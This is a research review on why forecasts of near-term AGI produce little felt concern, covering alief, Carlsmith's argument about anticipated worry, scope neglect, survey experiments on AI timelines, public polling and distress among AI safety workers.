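An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, which Gendler describes, shows how little an alief depends on what people know. The experimenter poured sugar from one container into two bottles. Participants then labelled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", choosing which label went where. They were still reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle, because the word "cyanide" affected them despite the "not".

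Someone who expects AGI soon is in the opposite position to the visitors on the walkway, who see danger but believe they are safe. Ben believes the world may be about to change, but his street and office look as they did last year and prompt the habits that suit an ordinary future. He may also have no clear picture of what to fear. Carlsmith could picture burnt cities when he thought about nuclear war, but when he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, the colleague answered "whirling knives".

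Applying Gendler's idea of alief to AI forecasts goes beyond her main examples, which are reactions that people have but can't justify. Part of the puzzle with AI is that people lack a reaction. The term has still caught on in the field, and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has an entry for it.

Gendler's account implies that Ben really believes his forecast and that his calm is separate from that belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, disagrees about cases like this. One of his examples is Kaipeng, who sincerely accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means being disposed to speak, act and feel in many ways that fit it. Kaipeng has only some of these dispositions, so it isn't quite right to say either that he believes death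 is not bad or that he lacks that belief.

Schwitzgebel also lists rival views. One is that people like Kaipeng switch between two opposite beliefs, which is close to how Hastings-Woodhouse describes her evenings. Another is that they hold both beliefs at once.

Applied to forecasts, Schwitzgebel's account suggests that one number may not describe a person's state of mind. Ben might bet as though the chance of AGI by 2029 were 30%, plan his career as though it were 10%, and feel as though it were zero. An interviewer who asked only for his probability would learn how he bets, but might wrongly assume that his plans and feelings matched.

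### Should foreseen worry count now?

Carlsmith noticed that people often became much more worried about AI when a new model came out, even if they had expected the model to be about that good. He had done it himself. He argues that anyone who can foresee becoming more worried should give catastrophe a higher probability now.

The argument rests on a rule of probability. If someone expects to respond reasonably to future evidence, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

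p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

Here p is today's probability, p₁, p₂, … are the possible later probabilities, and q₁, q₂, … are the chances of reaching each one.

Suppose Clara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's models will lead her to raise it to 50%. Even if she would otherwise drop to zero, the average of her possible future estimates is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, so her estimate today must be at least 30%, not 10%.

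The rule also limits how much people can expect their worry to grow. Nobody should give more than a 1/x chance that their probability will become x times as large. If Clara wants to stay at 10%, she can give at most a 20% chance that she will ever reach 50%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

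Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which didn't exist in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 42%. But when they imagine the model from a distance, they might put the chance of catastrophe with a scary smart GPT-6 at only 20%, which gives 18% overall. They would then agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, with the sale to happen only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but they will value it at $50 once GPT-6 turns out that way.

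Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in 2021, when he gave a 65% chance that AI of the relevant kind would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. These figures implied that if he faced such machines, he would put the danger at only about 8% (5/65). He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

A rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, though people sometimes state the rule as if this were impossible. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, and the passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall. The passenger is 80% confident of seeing no sign and becoming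 more worried. But the risk would then rise only to 10%, and the 20% chance that it will fall to zero keeps the average at 8%.

Many people's views about AGI follow this pattern. If Ben thinks AGI is dangerous and sees it getting closer, he should expect his worry to rise a little in most futures and fall a lot in a few. So a long run of revisions in one direction, like the one on Metaculus, is suspicious but doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. But it would be inconsistent for Ben to expect a large rise in most futures while keeping a low figure today.

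### When the later reaction is an overreaction

The averaging rule applies only if the later probabilities are reasonable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that, once on board, they will think a crash far more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand, because they know the fear will mislead them.

Clara can allow for this by averaging the probabilities that the evidence would justify, instead of the ones she expects to feel. If she thinks she will feel 50% but that the models will justify only 20%, her probability today should be at least 0.6 × 20% = 12%. To keep her 10%, she has to believe that the models will justify no more than about 17%. That means treating about two-thirds of the 50% as panic, and she needs a reason to do so.

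A nervous flyer has a very good reason to discount the fear, because millions of safe flights show how rare crashes are. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI. Carlsmith generally puts more trust in his future self, who will have seen more. He also thinks being close to events helps people grasp what the facts mean, as a soldier may understand casualties better than a journalist who has the accurate count. By the same reasoning, he accepts that if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he had imagined, that will be evidence that he is too worried now.

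But being close to something doesn't always improve judgement. In 2023 Carlsmith read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town held a Valentine's Day party. This made him more inclined to think he lived in a simulation, although a friend had told him months earlier to expect such things and he had agreed. He considers this shift a mistake. It felt much like the surge of worry he had when he tried the latest chatbots, so the strength of a reaction is a poor guide to whether it is worth heeding.

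The rule is also hard to apply. Carlsmith's worry changes from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, Clara's estimate may jump from 10% to 50% because she has remembered different arguments, and writing them all down would help her more than averaging her moods. The rule doesn't require anyone to feel afraid, either. Clara could raise her estimate from 10% to 30% and sleep just as well. Carlsmith warns that making catastrophe vivid isn't always productive, and treats staying motivated as a separate skill.

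### Why larger numbers add so little feeling

Scope neglect is concern that barely rises as the number of people or things affected rises. In the most famous study of it, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two American shopping malls how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each person read one of three versions of the question, involving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

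| Birds saved | People asked | Median payment | Average payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $25 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $25 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The average payment was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the study can't rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval in which the largest group's average was between $21 lower and $37 higher than the smallest group's. Even a $37 increase would be far from proportional, but a proportional increase would have required an average payment of $8,000, which most people can't afford. Similar payments therefore don't necessarily mean that people were no more concerned about the larger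 number of birds.

Exxon paid for the study as part of a legal fight over the oil that its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to use surveys of this kind to calculate what it owed, so it stood to gain if such surveys were unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in the 2010 edition that they chose their topics without pressure or guidance from the company. In the same edition, William Desvousges recalls that Exxon had sent economists a list of research ideas and that the bird study began as a response to it. He also says the result surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

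The other side also had funding, as Carson (2012) notes. The state of Alaska paid for a survey of what Americans would pay, which Carson helped carry out. The argument has since moved from whether people respond to scope at all to how strongly they should. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, defend a survey in which people offered significantly more to prevent greater damage. Desvousges and two co-authors had called the increase too small, and Chapman and colleagues reply that this criticism misreads the study.

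Boyle points out that the design was limited because each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare what is on offer. Someone who sees only the figure of 2,000 birds can't easily tell whether that is a lot. People usually encounter forecasts of AI catastrophe in the same way, as a single enormous number with nothing to compare it to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the bird study to human extinction in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). One explanation he discusses is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their offer on that picture. Another is that they pay for the satisfaction of having helped, which costs about the same for any number of birds. He adds, based on how people talk rather than on an experiment, that extinction seems to put people into a different way of thinking,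 so that someone who would never hurt a child may wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome and wanted to prevent it. But most also thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction.

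Someone who counts only the people killed should judge the first step worse, since it kills four times as many as the second. That answer looks wrong only to someone who also counts the generations who would never be born. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about long-term consequences, and more still when the future humanity would lose was very good. It seems that participants could care about the distant future but didn't think of it unprompted.

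Scope neglect can therefore help explain why a forecast of eight billion deaths doesn't feel much worse than one million. These studies all varied the size of a loss but never its date, so scope neglect doesn't explain why a forecast for 2029 feels like one for 2060.

### What calm could mean

A person's calm about a forecast is weak evidence of whether it is right. Carlsmith points out that people know they will die but mostly don't feel it until a doctor shows them the scans, and nobody treats their earlier calm as evidence that they would live for ever. Calm about a forecast may, however, reflect hidden doubt, a failure to think the forecast through, or a useful separation between what the person believes and what they dwell on. It could also have a simpler cause, such as expecting AGI to turn out well.

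Bets can help reveal hidden doubt. Ann says there is a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, so an even bet of $100 should be worth $80 to her on average (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100). If she refuses, and doesn't object to gambling in general, she probably doesn't believe the 90%. Money might mean little after AGI, so a bet on something sooner, such as METR's time horizon next summer, would be a fairer test.

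An interviewer could look for failures of reasoning by asking people what they expect to think after the next few models are released and checking their answers against the averaging rule. Clara's 10% would fail this check. Another sign of faulty reasoning would be a probability that changed depending on whom the person was with. In experiments that Yudkowsky describes, people in a room filling with smoke were less likely to report it if others in the room did nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse feels less urgency at the pub, which is not an error if she would give the same probability there as at her desk. If her probability also fell, she would be treating her housemates' good mood as evidence about AI.

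A useful separation between forecast and feeling should leave a person's decisions unchanged. Someone who achieves this would give steady probabilities, accept bets that match them and let the forecast guide their work, while feeling calm for most of the day. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule of working in one world and living in the other fits this description, though only her decisions over several years could show whether she follows it. There is also a practical reason for separation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Spencer Greenberg explains that vigilance prepares people for drastic action but harms body and mind if it never stops.

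Researchers could test these explanations in one study by recording people's probability estimates and feelings, showing them a new model that did only what they had predicted, and then asking again. If people's feelings changed but their estimates didn't, they would have kept the two separate. If their estimates rose and stayed higher, they had probably been neglecting something they already knew. A rise that faded after a month would be harder to interpret, because alarm might have inflated the estimates, or people might have stopped thinking about what they had seen.

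## How do people respond when told that advanced AI is near?

Hastings-Woodhouse and Carlsmith had thought a great deal about AI before they described the gap between their forecasts and their feelings. Most people have not, and may react quite differently to a short timeline. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how Americans react by giving them different dates for the arrival of transformative AI and asking how worried they were.

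### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make it possible to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group, the control, read no date.

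The participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced. They also gave their views on several policies, including limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy views. The university's summary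 calls the increase in concern modest.

The summary also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The abstract fits the later statement and contradicts the earlier one. The earlier statement may be a loose description of the combined result.

Menon and Zhang's results do not show that distant dates worry people more than near ones. In an invented example with about 610 people in each group, the average worry of two groups would have to differ by about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary) to be statistically significant. If the 2060 group was 0.13 above the control group, the 2030 group 0.09 and the 2026 group 0.08, only the 2060 result would be significant. The three groups combined would be 0.10 above the control group, which would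 also be significant because a larger group gives a more precise average. But the 2060 and 2026 groups would differ by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. Menon and Zhang could therefore have got their results even if the date made no difference, though they could also have missed a small real effect.

The participants' own estimates of when job losses would occur barely changed either. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Most participants apparently didn't accept the short timeline, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people can accept one and remain calm. They had read one short text, and the survey could not track whether they thought differently a month later. The experiment was also about jobs, so it can't show how people would react to a forecast of human extinction or of cured diseases.

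### Why nearness was expected to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which predicts that people think about distant events in general terms and close ones in detail. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, because it happens to someone unlike oneself, or because it is unlikely. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think about celebrating the couple's love. The day before, you are more likely to think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

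The theory suggests that people who hear a forecast of advanced AI in 2060 will think of something vague, like the future of work, while those who hear a forecast for 2026 will picture clearing their desks and missing a rent payment. If detailed pictures are more worrying, the nearer date should cause more concern.

The first step in this argument now looks weak. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, using a questionnaire that measures whether people describe actions by their purpose or by the steps involved. For instance, locking a door can be described as securing the house or as turning a key.

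The researchers repeated a 1998 experiment on distance in time with 2,941 people. The original effect was 0.92 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than one thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. The new estimate was 0.08, or about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Distance in space and unlikelihood had effects of 0.04 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Social distance appeared to have the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers allowed for some answers sounding more pleasant than others.

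A 2015 review of hundreds of earlier experiments testing the theory's predictions found a medium-sized effect. But a later reanalysis that corrected for publication bias estimated that the direct effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero, and the new experiments are consistent with that estimate. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore less surprising than it would have been ten years ago.

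Calderon and colleagues measured how abstractly people think, not how much they worry, and we would expect a nearer threat to cause more worry even without construal level theory. Anyone who was over 30 in March 2024 will be in their late sixties or older by 2060, so AI that arrives then will hardly threaten their job. If they were worried only for themselves, they should have been less worried about 2060. Either they were worried for other people, or they were reacting to the idea of automation and paying little attention to the year.

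### Was 2026 too soon to believe?

The researchers suggested afterwards that the 2060 forecast may have caused more worry because it seemed more credible. Someone who gives the 2026 forecast a 3% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 40% chance could easily find the 2060 forecast more disturbing. Construal level theory can also explain this, since a date that seems too early is close in time but distant in likelihood. This makes the theory harder to refute, because it could explain a rise in worry, a fall or no change.

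Menon and Zhang did not test whether people found the forecasts credible, so the suggestion remains a guess. They could have asked each participant how likely the forecast was to be right. If people who believed the 2026 date were much more worried than people who believed the 2060 date, disbelief would explain the weak average response.

Participants who doubted the 2026 forecast had good reason to, because it gave AI less than three years to become able to replace teachers and nurses. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, July 2026) reported that generative AI had had no statistically significant effect on layoffs or job openings in the most exposed occupations. The participants' reluctance to change their minds about jobs therefore served them well, at least for the first date, but it could hurt them if AI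 later automates the last parts of many jobs at once.

Disbelief in one early date can't fully explain why warnings change people's views so little. *No Rage Against Machines* (Zhang, Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three experiments in which warnings about automation left political views largely unchanged. The warnings didn't reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for policies to prepare workers. People may accept that jobs are at risk and still not want a universal basic income, for instance because they dislike the cost or don't trust the government to run it.

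In Lammers and colleagues' coronavirus experiments, by contrast, people who better understood the virus's growth became more willing to accept a lockdown. They had worked out the alarming number themselves, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants were given an expert's date. Distancing was also an obvious remedy for the virus. Researchers could test whether the method of persuasion made the difference by asking people to extend METR's time horizon in steps and then asking them about AI policy.

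### Do catastrophe stories distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction from AI draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

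Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
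| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
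| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

If catastrophe stories distracted people from AI's immediate harms, the estimates for those harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, just misses significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it is weak evidence of distraction. The results do show that what people read about AI can change their beliefs, at least for the length of a survey.

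Critics could reply that extinction could still crowd out discrimination in newspapers, which have limited space, and in parliaments, which have limited time, even if each reader cares about both. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

In the third experiment, people rated catastrophe as less likely than immediate harm but about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings look like scope neglect, but they may partly reflect the ten-point scale, which leaves little room to rate anything far above a serious social problem.

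Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude from their own tests of messages that campaigners should talk about more immediate harms. They argue that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They also argue that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's study offers some support, since people in it rated immediate harms as more likely. But Trippenbach and Scala's appeal to exponential growth bias has the same weakness as Meikle's, because people may doubt a catastrophe without misjudging growth.

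### When does the public expect advanced AI?

News that advanced AI is near can surprise only people who expected it to take longer. Survey results on what the public expects vary widely, largely because the questions differ.

*When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of Swedish adults conducted between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people randomly selected and invited, 1,026 took part. They said whether AI would bring about each of six developments and, if they said yes, chose a period in which it would happen. The results for four of the six appear below, as percentages of everyone who gave a usable answer.

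| Development | Within 5 years | In 6–10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1 | 35.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9.0 | 18.8 | 13.1 | 59.1 |
| AI performs all jobs as well as people | 4.8 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 71.6 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 3.1 | 6.4 | 24.5 | 66.1 |

Only 28.4% of the Swedes surveyed expected AI that could do all jobs as well as people, which the researchers treat as AGI. Nearly half of those who expected it thought it would come within ten years, and their median answer was 11 to 15 years. These figures differ from the abstract, which says that the public placed AGI more than 20 years away. Respondents disagreed more about whether AGI would ever arrive than about when.

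The yes-or-no question exaggerates that disagreement. Someone who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of ever arriving would have to say that it won't, and would be counted with people who think it impossible. The wording probably matters too. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since specialists' median answers differed by 69 years between two descriptions of nearly the same thing, a single question will not measure the public's timelines very well.

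Oddly, more Swedish respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that could do every job. These answers could be consistent, since a superintelligent program might still be unable to do physical work such as cutting hair. But some respondents may have thought of films when asked about superintelligence and of their workplace when asked about jobs.

Americans have given much shorter timelines. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* describes a nationally representative survey of Americans' views on AI, particularly AI that might have feelings. Pauketat and Manoli (2024) report from its 2023 data that people typically expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, so the three-year gap suggests that respondents understood AGI as something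 less capable than human-level AI.

An older American pilot survey, reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, avoided the problem with yes-or-no questions by asking for probabilities. The median respondent gave a 44% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. Respondents expected it earlier than AI experts did, as Meikle also found.

If many Americans already expected AGI within a few years, Menon and Zhang's 2026 forecast may have had little effect because it told them nothing new. Menon and Zhang suggest almost the opposite, that 2026 seemed too early to be credible. Each explanation could be right for different people, and someone could even expect AGI by 2026 without expecting it to take anyone's job. Researchers who repeat the experiment should ask participants for their own probabilities before showing them a forecast.

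### Polls after the September warnings

In September 2026, after resignations and public warnings from people at AI companies, several polling organisations asked Americans about AI. The answers show widespread concern:

- The Korean journalist Kim (2026), in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, reports a CNN poll of 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September. Asked about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence, 88% were more concerned than excited.
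- About two-thirds of respondents to another poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Most Americans also wanted slower development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought development was too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

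It is harder to say whether the September warnings caused any of this concern. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. But fear of extinction could have risen without affecting answers about daily life. Over a longer period, worry about jobs has increased somewhat. Gallup (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, but the share had been 75% in the survey before that.

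These results don't show when the public expects AGI either. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast and still expect AGI in 2050, and CNN asked about AI surpassing human intelligence "one day". The polls do show that people can be concerned about extinction, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought was hard to achieve. But people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

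Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those leaders make many of the best-known forecasts of short timelines, and some people may reject the forecasts for that reason. Distrust can also make people want more regulation, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development. So a person might dismiss a chief executive's prediction of AGI by 2028 as advertising and still want the government to regulate the company.

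### Do people change their plans?

People can tell a pollster they are worried without acting on it. Changes to work, saving or family life would be better evidence that people take short timelines seriously, but the best data on such changes are about fear of losing a job rather than AGI.

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. In the last wave, they asked every participant for the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. About half of all workers gave less than 5% (53% of those who didn't use AI at work and 40% of those who did).

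Workers who used AI more were also more afraid of it. An extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2 percentage point higher estimate of job loss, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. Those who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more worried than those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that workers who use AI learn what it can replace. If so, a few weeks with a capable model might change people's expectations more than an expert's forecast does. But the causation could also run the other way, because someone who fears being replaced has a reason to practise using AI.

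Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that workers who fear being laid off change how much they spend and how they look for jobs, even before they lose anything. It would be reasonable to expect the same from workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, but that research was about ordinary layoffs.

A person who expects transformative AI, rather than just a layoff, could have reason to save less. Money saved for 2045 is no use after extinction, and it is worth less to someone who will be rich by then anyway. Economists often summarise this with a simplified rule for the interest rate at which people are willing to save:

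r = δ + x + θg

Here δ is impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Interest rates rise whether people expect AI to bring faster growth or a higher chance of extinction. With δ at 1%, x at zero, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they expect growth of 2% but a 5% chance of extinction every year, it rises to 8%.

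The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term interest rates (after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Interest rates are a useful test of investors' beliefs because investors lose money when they are wrong. But rates could be low either because investors rejected short timelines or because they never considered them, and heavy government borrowing could also make rates high.

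An older comparison is the fear of nuclear war. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans had saved less when the Doomsday Clock, a magazine's symbolic measure of the danger, stood closer to midnight. This fits the theory that people save less when they fear a catastrophe. But the clock had moved only a few times, and inflation, taxes and pensions changed over the same decades, so the study is weak evidence about what people would do if they expected AGI by 2029.

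Decisions about study are easier to test, because researchers can change what people believe and then offer them a course. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registered plan for an experiment in June 2026, has participants watch one of three videos and records whether they opt in to learning new skills. *Anticipating AI*, another registered experiment, ran from July 2025 to September 2026 and examined how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. Even a clear effect on course sign-ups would not show that people leave university or change careers.

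Much of the discussion of larger decisions relies on personal accounts. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, is a documented career change. Such accounts show that a forecast can affect someone's life, but not how often this happens, because people who quit a job over AI are much more likely to write about it than people who read the same forecast and kept their jobs.

Any effect of short timelines on having children would be particularly hard to measure. People with short timelines may be younger, or more likely to live in expensive cities and have demanding jobs, all of which could delay children regardless of their beliefs about AI. The forecast could also make some couples reluctant to bring a child into a dangerous decade and lead others to stop waiting. A survey that asked only whether AI had influenced their plans would count both groups as affected without recording whether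 they had become more or less likely to have a child. Researchers would learn more by recording people's timelines and plans now and checking several years later who had become parents.

Expecting disaster may also make people less politically active. Goods, a political science doctoral student at the University of Michigan, found that people with an apocalyptic mindset were less motivated to vote and took part less in other political activities. But Goods was not studying AI forecasts specifically, and people who already felt powerless may have been more inclined to expect the worst. In the September CNN poll, by contrast, 64% of registered voters said that AI and data centres would be a very important factor in the November elections. Neither result shows how a short timeline affects turnout. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen voters a short forecast and then checking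 public records to see whether they voted.

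## How much distress do people working on AI risk report, and what causes it?

People working on AI safety find it harder than most to put a short timeline aside, because the forecast is part of their work. In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed them and people working on other global problems. He discussed the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

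### Greenberg's survey

Greenberg's team gave people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and effective altruism community building a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they faced in their work. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

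| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties. About half (52%) said these difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder.

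These figures depend partly on the question format, because people will tick listed problems they would never have brought up themselves. When respondents described their difficulties in their own words, about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationship problems and about 9% mentioned fear of death. Both figures are probably too low, since people tend to write about whatever troubles them most.

Psychologists use "burnout" to mean exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged stress at work, but Greenberg notes that people use it for anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. So we can't tell how many of the 59% met the psychologists' definition.

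### Who answered, and what they weren't asked

In a random sample of this size, the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving would have a margin of error of 9 to 13 percentage points. But the sample wasn't random, and people with something to say about mental health may have been more willing to fill in a survey about it. Suppose that only 30% of people in these fields had considered cutting back or leaving, and that they were twice as likely as their colleagues to respond. Their share of the respondents would be

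(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 46%,

which is almost exactly what Greenberg found. The bias could also run the other way. If exhausted people were half as likely to respond, a result of 45% would mean that the true share was about 62%. The survey also missed anyone who had already quit because of the strain.

Greenberg doesn't mention asking respondents when they expected AGI, so his figures can't show whether people like Ann, who is nearly sure of AGI by 2029, are more distressed than colleagues who expect it in 2050. Some respondents may have had no view on AGI at all. Someone who works on factory farming, for example, can feel guilty about taking a holiday for reasons unrelated to AI.

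Comparing respondents who work on different causes could have helped show whether short timelines explain the distress. If people working on animal welfare were as distressed as people working on AI, short timelines would probably not be the main source. But Greenberg doesn't give separate results for the two groups, and the survey was probably too small to compare them. With 40 people in each group, the percentages reporting distress would have to differ by about 22 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

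### Loneliness, sick leave and a resignation

An organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people about careers in AI safety, then surveyed 37, of whom 17 worked in the field and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 14 said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a career, 12 said sometimes, and 10 said rarely or never. Most respondents (83%) had feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes.

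Many of these people were looking for work in a small field far from its main centres, which can be lonely in any profession. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle (3.1), followed by a lack of mentors (3.0) and confusion about how much training they needed (2.7). But the organiser had asked about obstacles to a career, so the list did not include fear of AI.

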